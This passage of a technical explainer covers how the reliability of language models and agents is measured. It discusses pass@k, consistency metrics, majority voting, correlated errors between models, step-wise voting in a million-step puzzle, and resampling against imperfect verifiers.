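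*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines why the curve has this shape, which also appears in repeated attempts to break models' safeguards. On any one question, the chance of no success in k runs is (1 − p_i)^k, which falls exponentially with k, much faster than a power law.

Differences in difficulty between questions can produce the slower curve. Suppose the p_i are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of (1 − p_i)^k is then 1/(k + 1), so 9% of questions remain unsolved after 10 runs, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. If every question had a p_i of 0.5, only 0.1% would remain after 10 runs. When the p_i are spread out, the first few runs solve the easy questions, and later gains come from questions with a very small p_i. The exponent b depends on how common such questions are. If the share of questions with a p_i below some small value x is proportional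 to x^b, the unsolved share falls roughly as k^(−b).

If some questions have a p_i of zero, pass@k levels off below 1, as it does at 0.90 for System A. A test can't establish that a question's p_i is zero, because even 1,000 failed runs are compatible with a p_i of up to 0.3%, by the rule of three. Extending a fitted curve beyond the largest k tested therefore assumes that the unsolved questions are solvable.

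Pass@k also counts a right answer however the system reached it, so a large k rewards guessing when a question has few possible answers. Random guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options have a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of 94%. Every answer in the AIME mathematics competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1% but a pass@1024 of 64%. A high score at such a k is weak evidence of mathematical ability unless somebody reads the working. Guessing matters much less in programming, where random text almost never passes a set of tests. It also contributes little to pass^k, since five random guesses on a four-option question are all correct only 0.1% of the time.

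### Twelve measures of agent reliability

Rabanser and colleagues propose a wider set of measures. They surveyed how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making assess reliability, and derived four dimensions of reliability and twelve metrics for AI agents. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs of a task have the same outcome? Do they use the same kinds of actions? Do they take those actions in the same order? Do they use similar amounts of time and money? |
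| Robustness | How much of its accuracy does the agent keep when tools fail, when data formats change, and when the user words the request differently? |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its success rate (calibration)? Is it higher on successes than on failures (discrimination)? How large is the squared gap between confidence and outcome (Brier score)? |
| Safety | How often does the agent avoid breaking rules? How mild are the violations that occur? |

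The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores, and the Brier score alone represents predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide rare but catastrophic harm.

Their preprint covered 14 models. The version they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 covers 15, from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo, released in early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after faulty ones were removed. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations.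 They changed the format of the data, simulated tool failures, and asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, lists the current scores. The table gives the lowest and highest among the 15 agents.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
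| Same outcome | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same kinds of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Robustness to tool failures | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Even the most consistent agent gives mixed results on some tasks. For example, a score of 0.87 would result if all five runs agreed on 80% of the tasks and split four to one on the rest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

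When the request was reworded, the worst-affected agent lost 24% of its accuracy and the least affected lost 4%. Most agents lost less accuracy from tool failures, but the published pseudocode suggests that this test was mild. The software triggers a fault on 20% of tool calls and then retries up to three times by itself, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. An error therefore reaches the agent on only about 2% of calls.

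Calibration improved clearly in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Newer agents' confidence is therefore closer to their success rate on average, but it isn't necessarily lower on the tasks they got wrong.

The main conclusion is that accuracy rose rapidly over about two years but reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

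How far reliability lags depends partly on the scale. All 15 agents have robustness scores between 0.84 and 0.99, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. Across the agents on the dashboard, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability works out at about 0.92. More accurate agents are nearly always more reliable by this measure, but the reliability scores cover a narrower range. Some of this correlation comes from the Brier score, because an agent that always reports 90% confidence gets 0.91 for predictability if it succeeds on 90% of tasks and 0.35 if it succeeds on 20%. A review on PREreview, a platform for open reviews of preprints, also objects that equal weights don't suit every application, and raises the possibility that some of the twelve metrics measure the same property twice.

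The temperature settings may also have affected the trend in consistency. The older models mostly ran at temperature zero, while the reasoning models, including several of the newest, ran at their makers' default settings. If those defaults involve random sampling, the newer models had an extra source of variation. Small differences on τ-bench also mean little because, with only 26 tasks, the standard error of an outcome-consistency score can reach 0.09.

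### The outcome-consistency formula

The score for "same outcome" has changed since the preprint. According to Princeton's *Methodology* page from March 2026, the original formula for one task was

outcome consistency = 1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂)),

where p̂ is the share of the K runs that succeeded and s² is the sample variance of the results, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The software added a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and replaced negative scores with zero.

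For results of this kind, the sample variance equals K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂). When a task's results are mixed, the fraction is therefore K/(K − 1) and the formula gives −1/(K − 1), which the software sets to zero. When all runs agree, the variance is zero and the score is 1. The average over all tasks is then the share of tasks on which all K runs agreed, which equals 1 − (pass@K − pass^K) estimated from those K runs. By this formula, GLM-5.3-Flash would score 0.77 on the 48 tasks described above and 1 on the 18 tasks it never solved.

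Four readers noticed the mistake independently, and the conference version uses a new formula:

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)².

A task on which four of five runs agree now scores 0.36 instead of zero. *New Paper*, a blog post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the preprint, gives a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency. That range is not comparable with the dashboard's 0.55 to 0.87, because the new formula gives a higher score to the same mixed results.

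The next table applies both formulas to four imaginary systems, with five runs per question. The scores are averages over many repetitions of the test.

| System | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 | Original consistency | New consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.99999 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Right half the time on every question | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
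| Always wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both versions depend on the number of runs, K. System B's original score would fall from 0.82 with two runs to 0.59 with five and 0.35 with ten, and would approach zero as K grew. Its new score would fall from 0.82 to 0.71 and 0.68, and would approach 0.64. On average, the new score exceeds its long-run value by 4p_i(1 − p_i)/K, because a few runs can agree by luck. Rabanser and colleagues accept this because they want to describe the runs they observed rather than estimate what further runs would show. An evaluator who wants the long-run value can use (K(2p̂ − 1)² − 1)/(K − 1), which averages 0.64 for System B at any K above one.

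The new formula also ties consistency more closely to accuracy. It divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible at any accuracy, although the paper's appendix still describes the measure as normalized by the largest variance possible at a given accuracy. A system whose errors are purely random, with the same p_i on every question, would have a long-run score of 0.96 at a 1% error rate, 0.64 at 10%, 0 at 50% and 0.64 again at 90%. The intraclass correlation ρ, which compares the variation between questions with the total variation, would be 0 for this system at all four error rates and 1 for System A. It therefore better separates random errors from errors that recur on the same questions, but it is undefined for a system that is always right or always wrong.

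### Whether reliability should be separate from accuracy

In their post, Rabanser and colleagues associate accuracy with how often an agent fails and reliability with how it fails. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a person who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that sufficiently capable agents will be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfectly accurate agent is also perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. They think an agent acting alone when the stakes are high would need an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999% before its unpredictability stopped mattering. Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but they concede that its progress need not be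 slow in absolute terms, since a straight-line extension of their trend would reach full reliability in three years. They do not expect a straight line, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the last.

Consistency is also not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time, and suggest that users ignore or reweight any metric that conflicts with their purpose. Even where consistency is valuable, an operator can increase it without preventing any errors. If greedy decoding made System B behave like System A, its pass^5 would rise from 0.59 to 0.90 and its outcome consistency to 1, but its error rate would stay at 10%.

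The more serious problem is that an agent can get a high consistency score by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on Princeton's dashboard succeeds on 16.7% of tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth highest of the 15 agents. Rabanser and colleagues ask evaluators to report reliability alongside accuracy. This keeps readers from mistaking consistent failure for good performance as long as the two numbers stay together, but consistent failure still raises the overall reliability score.

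*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ-bench to Southeast Asian languages, avoids this by dividing pass^3 by pass@1. The ratio is the chance that an agent that has just succeeded on a task would succeed on two more runs of it. It is 1 for System A and 0.81 for System B, and it is undefined for an agent that always fails. But an agent that solves one task in a hundred, and solves it every time, also scores 1, even though its pass^3 is 0.01.

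## Majority voting and averaging

In *majority voting*, also called self-consistency, an operator runs the system several times on the same question and takes the most frequent final answer. The operator needs a way to tell whether two answers are the same, but doesn't need a verifier. Voting can remove most random errors, but it preserves systematic ones, and if the system gives a wrong answer more often than any other, voting can select that answer every time.

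### The binomial formula

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the operator takes K independent runs, where K is odd. The majority is right if more than half of the runs are right. If each run succeeds with probability p, then

probability of a right majority = sum over j from (K + 1)/2 to K of C(K, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(K − j).

With p = 0.9 and five votes, the three terms are 0.073, 0.328 and 0.590, which add up to 0.991. With p = 0.4, five votes lower the probability of a right answer to 0.317. As K grows, this probability approaches 1 for any p above one half and 0 for any p below it.

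Majority voting therefore cuts System B's error rate from 10% to 0.9% with five votes and to 0.03% with eleven. System A's error rate stays at 10% with any number of votes.

### More than two possible answers

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote by being more frequent than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. If a model gives the right answer on 40% of runs and six different wrong answers on 10% each, a vote over enough runs will almost certainly be right. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) describes the opposite case. On one fact-checking question, GPT-3.5 chose the right option on 34% of runs and one wrong option on 56%, so a vote over many runs almost always returns the wrong one.

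*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the gap in probability between the two most likely answers. With two possible answers and p = 0.6, it takes about 65 votes to have a 95% chance of a correct majority. At p = 0.55, the gap is half as large and it takes about 270 votes.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

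Most tests contain some questions that voting helps and others that it harms. The table shows the accuracy on a test of two-answer questions, half with p = 0.9 and half with p = 0.4.

| Votes | Questions with p = 0.9 | Questions with p = 0.4 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.650 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.662 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.317 | 0.654 |
| 7 | 0.997 | 0.290 | 0.644 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.154 | 0.577 |
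| 101 | 1.000 | 0.021 | 0.510 |

Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 7.2 points on the easy questions and lowers it by 4.8 on the hard ones. Going from three to five raises accuracy by only 1.9 points on the easy questions, because there is little room left for improvement, and lowers it by 3.5 on the hard ones.

A formula in the proofs of Chen, Davis and colleagues gives the size of each step. Two additional votes change the accuracy on a question by

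C(K, M) × (p(1 − p))^M × (2p − 1), where M = (K + 1)/2.

The sign of each change depends on whether p is above one half. The changes shrink more slowly on questions with p near one half, where p(1 − p) is largest, so they eventually outweigh the changes on the other questions. In the example, p(1 − p) is 0.09 for the easy questions and 0.24 for the hard ones, so the hard ones determine the later trend. If the two groups had p = 0.65 and p = 0.1 instead, accuracy would first fall slightly and then rise.

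When accuracy rises and then falls, the best number of votes is approximately

K* = 2 × ln(α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))) ÷ ln(p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))),

where α is the share of easy questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the success probabilities of the easy and hard ones. This gives 2.8 for the table, where the best number is three. If three quarters of the questions were easy, it would give 5.1, and direct calculation confirms that five votes would then be best. The paper's theorem about the shape of the curve is less dependable, because some of its printed conditions appear to be swapped. For equal groups with p = 0.85 and p = 0.4 it predicts a steady rise, but the accuracies for one, three, five and seven votes are 0.625, 0.646, 0.645 and 0.639.

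Chen, Davis and colleagues observed the same pattern in practice. They gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions from four tests, covering school physics, common misconceptions, graduate-level science and fact-checking. On the fact-checking test, accuracy first rose and then fell as they increased the number of votes from 2 to 1,000. It rose on questions where the right answer was the model's most frequent answer and fell on the rest. When questions have more than two levels of difficulty, accuracy can change direction more often. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that some mixtures of difficulty levels produce infinitely many reversals.

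### Where voting levels off

With enough votes, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling and measures it in stored answers from older Llama models. Llama-3.2-1B answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times, and about 27% of single answers were right. Voting raised accuracy to 45% by about 64 votes, and further votes changed it little, although 88% of the problems had at least one right answer among the 256. Only 20% of the problems were answered correctly on more than half of the runs, so more than half of the successes under voting came from problems where the right answer was the most frequent but not a majority. On easier school problems, voting raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 77% to 87%, where it levelled off.

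More recent models gain less from majority voting. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that their gains level off early and that accuracy sometimes falls when many samples are used. It suggests that extra samples introduce noise on problems the model had already solved. The binomial formula does not support that explanation, since more votes help whenever p is above one half. The falls are more likely to come from questions on which the most common answer is wrong, and small falls may be due to chance.

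*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared single answers with votes among eight answers on 500 mathematics problems. Four reasoning models started at 95–96% accuracy and gained 1.1 points on average, while four configurations without reasoning started at 84–90% and gained 3.5 points. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On four other tests, it removed about 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the errors from the configurations without reasoning. By contrast, a vote among seven answers would remove 97% of System B's errors. Most of the tested models' errors were therefore systematic, or at least frequent enough to survive a vote. Kim, Gu and colleagues likewise found that the failures remaining after voting were concentrated in particular kinds of problems.

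Althoubi also tested whether reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights, so he could change this one feature and keep the model the same. He calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to a problem match. If n runs on a problem are wrong and n_a of them give wrong answer a, this probability is

sum over wrong answers a of n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

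If three of five wrong runs agree and the other two each match no other run, the result is 6/20, or 0.3. With reasoning switched on, the average rose in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five tests. For the smaller model on the 500 mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Many of the individual differences are statistically uncertain, and the ten comparisons are not independent because the two models are related.

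This concentration makes voting less effective on the problems that a reasoning model still gets wrong. However, reasoning also reduced the share of problems answered correctly in fewer than half of the runs, from an average of 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, which may be why voting removed a similar share of errors in both groups on the mathematics problems.

Althoubi tested seven methods of giving more weight to confident answers, based on signals such as the probability the model assigned to its answer. Across 280 combinations of method, model and test, none was significantly better than plain voting after a correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases.

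Voting can also be worse than a single greedy answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, compared the two on two models with at most a billion parameters, each in a 16-bit and a compressed 4-bit version. They used 200 problems from each of two mathematics tests and took five votes at a temperature of 0.7. Depending on the model and test, voting changed 4% to 12.5% of the greedy answers from wrong to right and 3% to 10.5% from right to wrong. Overall, accuracy rose by 1.5 to 7 percentage points in seven of the eight cases.

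In the eighth case, compressed Qwen fell from 12.5% to 9.5% on the harder test. Voting corrected eight answers and spoiled 14. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time, so this is weak evidence that voting hurt overall. When voting spoiled an answer, the winning answer had no more than two of the five votes in 80–90% of cases, and the right answer was among the five but lost in 42–67%. Some of these were near-ties that more votes might have decided differently, but more votes would not help where a wrong answer was more likely than the right one.

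### Averaging numerical scores

When the output is a number, such as a grade or a price estimate, an operator can average the runs. If the runs on a question are independent, then

mean squared error of the average = bias² + variance of one run / K,

where the bias is the difference between the long-run average of the outputs and the true value. Averaging reduces only the second term.

Suppose a model grades an essay that deserves 70 points, and its grades average 75 with a standard deviation of 8. The typical error, measured as the square root of the mean squared error, is 9.4 points for one run and 5.4 for the average of 16 runs, and it never falls below 5 however many runs are averaged. After 100 runs, a 95% confidence interval based on the spread of the grades would be about 73.4 to 76.6. This interval would be a good estimate of the model's average grade for the essay, but it would exclude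 the 70 points the essay deserves.

Averaging also works badly when the answers fall into separate groups. Suppose a model correctly reports a length of 100 metres on 60% of runs but mistakenly converts it to feet on the other 40%, returning 328. The average over many runs approaches 191, which no run returns. The majority vote or median over many runs would almost certainly be 100.

### Polling different models

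Runs of the same model share its systematic errors, so an operator might ask several different models, hoping that their weaknesses differ. Suppose three models each always fail on a tenth of the questions, as System A does. If their failures are independent, two or more models fail together on 2.8% of questions, so voting reduces the error rate from 10% to at most 2.8%. If all three fail on the same tenth and give the same wrong answers, the error rate stays at 10%.

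The same problem affects averages. If n results each have variance σ² and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, the variance of their sum consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The factor in brackets also limits the value of repeated runs on one question. It keeps the variance from falling below ρσ², however large n becomes. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement of nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.39. By this formula, the nine were equivalent to about two independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

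### Independently written programs

Software engineers met this problem long before language models existed. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) describes an experiment with 27 versions of one program, which students at two American universities wrote from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before the researchers ran it on a million inputs.

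Each version was quite reliable on its own. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and eight versions failed together on two inputs.

Majority voting would still have reduced the failure rate about 19-fold. According to the published counts, a randomly chosen version failed on about 700 inputs per million, while at least two of three randomly chosen versions failed together on about 37. If the versions had failed independently, there would have been only about one joint failure per million.

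Programmers can produce such joint failures without copying from each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, explained this by differences in the difficulty of inputs. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a given input. Then, for two independently written versions,

probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

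Suppose a version's failure probability θ is zero on 80% of inputs and 0.5 on the other 20%. Each version then fails 10% of the time, and if failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 1% of inputs. They actually both fail on 5%, because all the failures occur on the same difficult 20% of inputs.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models have more in common than those programmers, since their training data overlap and some are modified versions of others. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined stored answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

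| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers allowed for these similarities. Choosing the best models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors.

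Some of this agreement may come from faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions from the MMLU-Pro test that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same wrong option, and the paper attributes some of this agreement to flawed questions. If the answer key is wrong, models that choose the right answer will appear to make the same mistake.

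A vote among different models can do worse than the best of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average. The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and concludes that the models collectively know the answers. But guessing inflates this figure, as it does pass@k. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

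### A reliability study of three models

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested voting on a task with safety consequences. Three models read images of web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and returned the hazard codes listed for a substance. An answer counted as correct only if the complete set of codes matched the official record. Each model processed nine substances ten times. The software then kept each code that a majority of the models reported.

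| System | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 |

Voting corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures. In the remaining case, a call to Gemini failed for technical reasons, so the other two models had to agree on every code, and Qwen omitted a code.

The vote was far more reliable than Qwen but no better than GPT-5-mini, which never failed. Using a Bayesian model, Tunctürk and colleagues estimated failure rates of 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini and 1.2% to 5.0% for the vote on a mix of substances in which 80% have more than one hazard code. These ranges come from varying the prior assumptions and do not include sampling error. The study is also much smaller than 90 runs per model suggests. All seven Gemini failures came from one substance, and the Qwen failures came from three others. With so few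 substances, the lack of overlap is very weak evidence about whether the models' errors are correlated.

The researchers also considered failures in the software that combines the answers. If this software fails with probability v, and the models produce a wrong majority with probability m, then

failure probability of the whole system = v + (1 − v) × m.

Adding more models can reduce m, but the system's failure probability never falls below v. If v were 5%, the estimated failure rate would be 8.3% to 10.8%, hardly better than the 8.2% to 12.6% for Gemini alone. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend comparing a vote with the best single model instead of the average one, and testing the combining software like any other component, including what it does when a model is unavailable.

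### Errors that accumulate over many steps

Even a small error rate matters in a task with many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and no error is repaired, the probability of completing s steps without an error is p^s. When p is 0.999, this is about 0.37 for 1,000 steps and practically zero for a million. Agents that correct their mistakes will do better than this. More tasks will also succeed if the failures are concentrated in a few of them.

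Voting on the final results of complete runs helps little with very long tasks, because hardly any run will be entirely right. Voting at each step corrects errors before later steps can build on them. With three votes per step, a step reliability of 0.999 rises to 0.999997. The probability of completing 1,000 steps then rises from 0.37 to 0.997, but the probability of completing a million steps is still only 0.05.

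Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a stricter rule. The software keeps drawing answers to a step until one is k votes ahead of every other. With two possible answers and p above one half,

probability of choosing the right answer = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For s steps, raising this to the power s gives the probability of success on the whole task.

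| Step reliability | Required lead (k) | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | more than 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 4 | more than 0.999 | 0.99 |

The extra cost is modest, because a step with a reliability of 0.999 needs only slightly more than three votes on average to reach a lead of three. To complete the task with probability t, the smallest sufficient lead is

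k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At a step reliability of 0.999 and a target of 95%, a lead of three votes is enough for a million steps, and a lead of four is enough for a billion.

### The million-step experiment

Meyerson and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant's AI Lab, applied this method to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a pile of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments that the paper describes, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks but failed with more.

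The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without extended reasoning. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return a single move and the resulting position. The software discarded any response longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since preliminary tests had linked both to confused reasoning. It took the first vote at temperature zero and the others at 0.1, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes.

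The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Most steps needed only the first three votes, but one needed 18. In that position, the model often misread which end of a list represented the top of a pile. The wrong votes in the paper's samples made the same illegal move but gave two different resulting positions, so they didn't count as the same answer. The right answer eventually won, and further samples confirmed that it was the most likely one.

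Several features of the task made this possible:

- The prompt included a complete strategy, so the model only had to carry out instructions. It had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn and make the only other legal move in between.
- The steps were small and similar, and the current position and previous move contained everything the model needed to know about earlier steps.
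- Each step had exactly one right answer under the strategy, so the software could compare votes by exact matching.
- The right answer was more likely than any wrong one at every step that the system encountered.

Few tasks outside puzzles have all of these features. A step in writing a legal brief or repairing a large program may have many acceptable answers, and the system may first have to decide what the steps are. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had models split multiplication problems into smaller parts and vote on both the split and the results. With enough votes, the system solved all of the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones.

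The Towers of Hanoi result comes from one complete run, so it does not show how often the system would succeed. Errors were also not fully independent between votes. When the researchers accepted long or badly formatted responses, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than a uniform error rate would predict. Discarding those responses reduced the number of such steps. If the model's most likely move had been wrong at even one of the million steps, more votes would have made the run more likely to fail.

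## Resampling until an answer passes a check

Voting fails when the most frequent answer is wrong, but a verifier may still accept a right answer that appears on only one run in a hundred. In the simplest procedure, rejection sampling, the software draws answers one at a time, runs the verifier on each, and returns the first one that passes.

### How accurate the accepted answers are

On one question, let p be the per-question success probability, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A run produces a right answer that passes with probability pt, and a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − p)f. In all other cases the verifier rejects the answer and the software starts again with the same probabilities. Whichever attempt finally passes,

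accuracy of the returned answer = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts raise the chance that the software returns an answer, but not the chance that the returned answer is right. The table assumes that the verifier accepts every right answer (t = 1).

| Success probability (p) | Accuracy if f = 0.1 | Accuracy if f = 0.01 | Average attempts if f = 0.1 |
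|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 9.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, the odds that a returned answer is right are the original odds, p to 1 − p, multiplied by t/f. Halving both t and f therefore leaves the accuracy unchanged but doubles the average number of attempts.

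Operators usually limit the number of attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that the chance of returning a right answer within N attempts is the accuracy above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that any one attempt passes. With p = 0.1, t = 1 and f = 0.1, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of including a right answer (pass@20), but the software returns a right answer only 52% of the time. In most of the other cases, it accepts a wrong answer first.

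With this verifier, System B's error rate falls from 10% to 1.1%. The result for System A depends on the limit on attempts. If its wrong answers vary from run to run and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, one attempt per question produces a wrong answer on 1% of all questions and no answer on 9%. The share of questions answered wrongly rises to 4.1% with up to five attempts, 8.8% with up to 20 and 10% with no limit. If System A instead repeats the same wrong answer and the verifier always gives the same result for it, extra attempts have no effect.

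A verifier that rejects right answers can also do harm when few attempts are allowed. Iyengar examined stored attempts by a programming agent at 492 real software issues from the SWE-bench Verified test, with a language model judging each proposed repair. With one attempt per issue, discarding repairs that the judge scored below 0.5 reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had no second attempt to replace the correct repairs that were discarded. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one with four or more.

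### Programs that pass a limited set of tests

The best-known measurements come from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), which the ICLR machine-learning conference accepted for 2026. The paper used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original unit tests served as the verifier, and much larger sets of tests for the same tasks determined which programs were correct. Each model generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, at a temperature of 0.8.

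Some of the false positives show what the original tests failed to check. One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also dropped the decimal part of each number, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program was supposed to sort a list of number words but returned only one copy of any repeated word.

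Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could have matched GPT-4o's accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that happen to pass the tests.

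The accuracy formula predicts much of this difference without that explanation. If the verifier accepts a tenth of every model's wrong programs, 99% of the programs it accepts are correct for a model with p = 0.9, and 53% for a model with p = 0.1. But strong models' wrong programs pass more often than weak models' do. Iyengar analysed the published samples for 17 models and found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Strong models' errors are probably more often small mistakes that only unusual inputs reveal.

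Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two papers use "false-positive rate" for different quantities. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, which rises with a model's ability. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls as ability rises. Both trends can hold at once. With Iyengar's two rates, and invented success probabilities of 0.1 for the weak model and 0.9 for the strong one, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

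Stroebl and colleagues report that the result comes largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the tasks involve writing short functions, so the measured percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the limit follows from the formula and applies to any model whose wrong answers sometimes pass.

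### Why later attempts do worse

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a false positive does harm, as when a company installs a program with a hidden bug. For each limit on attempts, they scored a correct program as 1, gave a false positive a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and scored 0 if no program passed. They averaged the total over 1,000 random orderings of the stored samples. The best limit was often below ten attempts, even though they treated computing as free. With a penalty of 4, it was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. With higher penalties, it could be zero.

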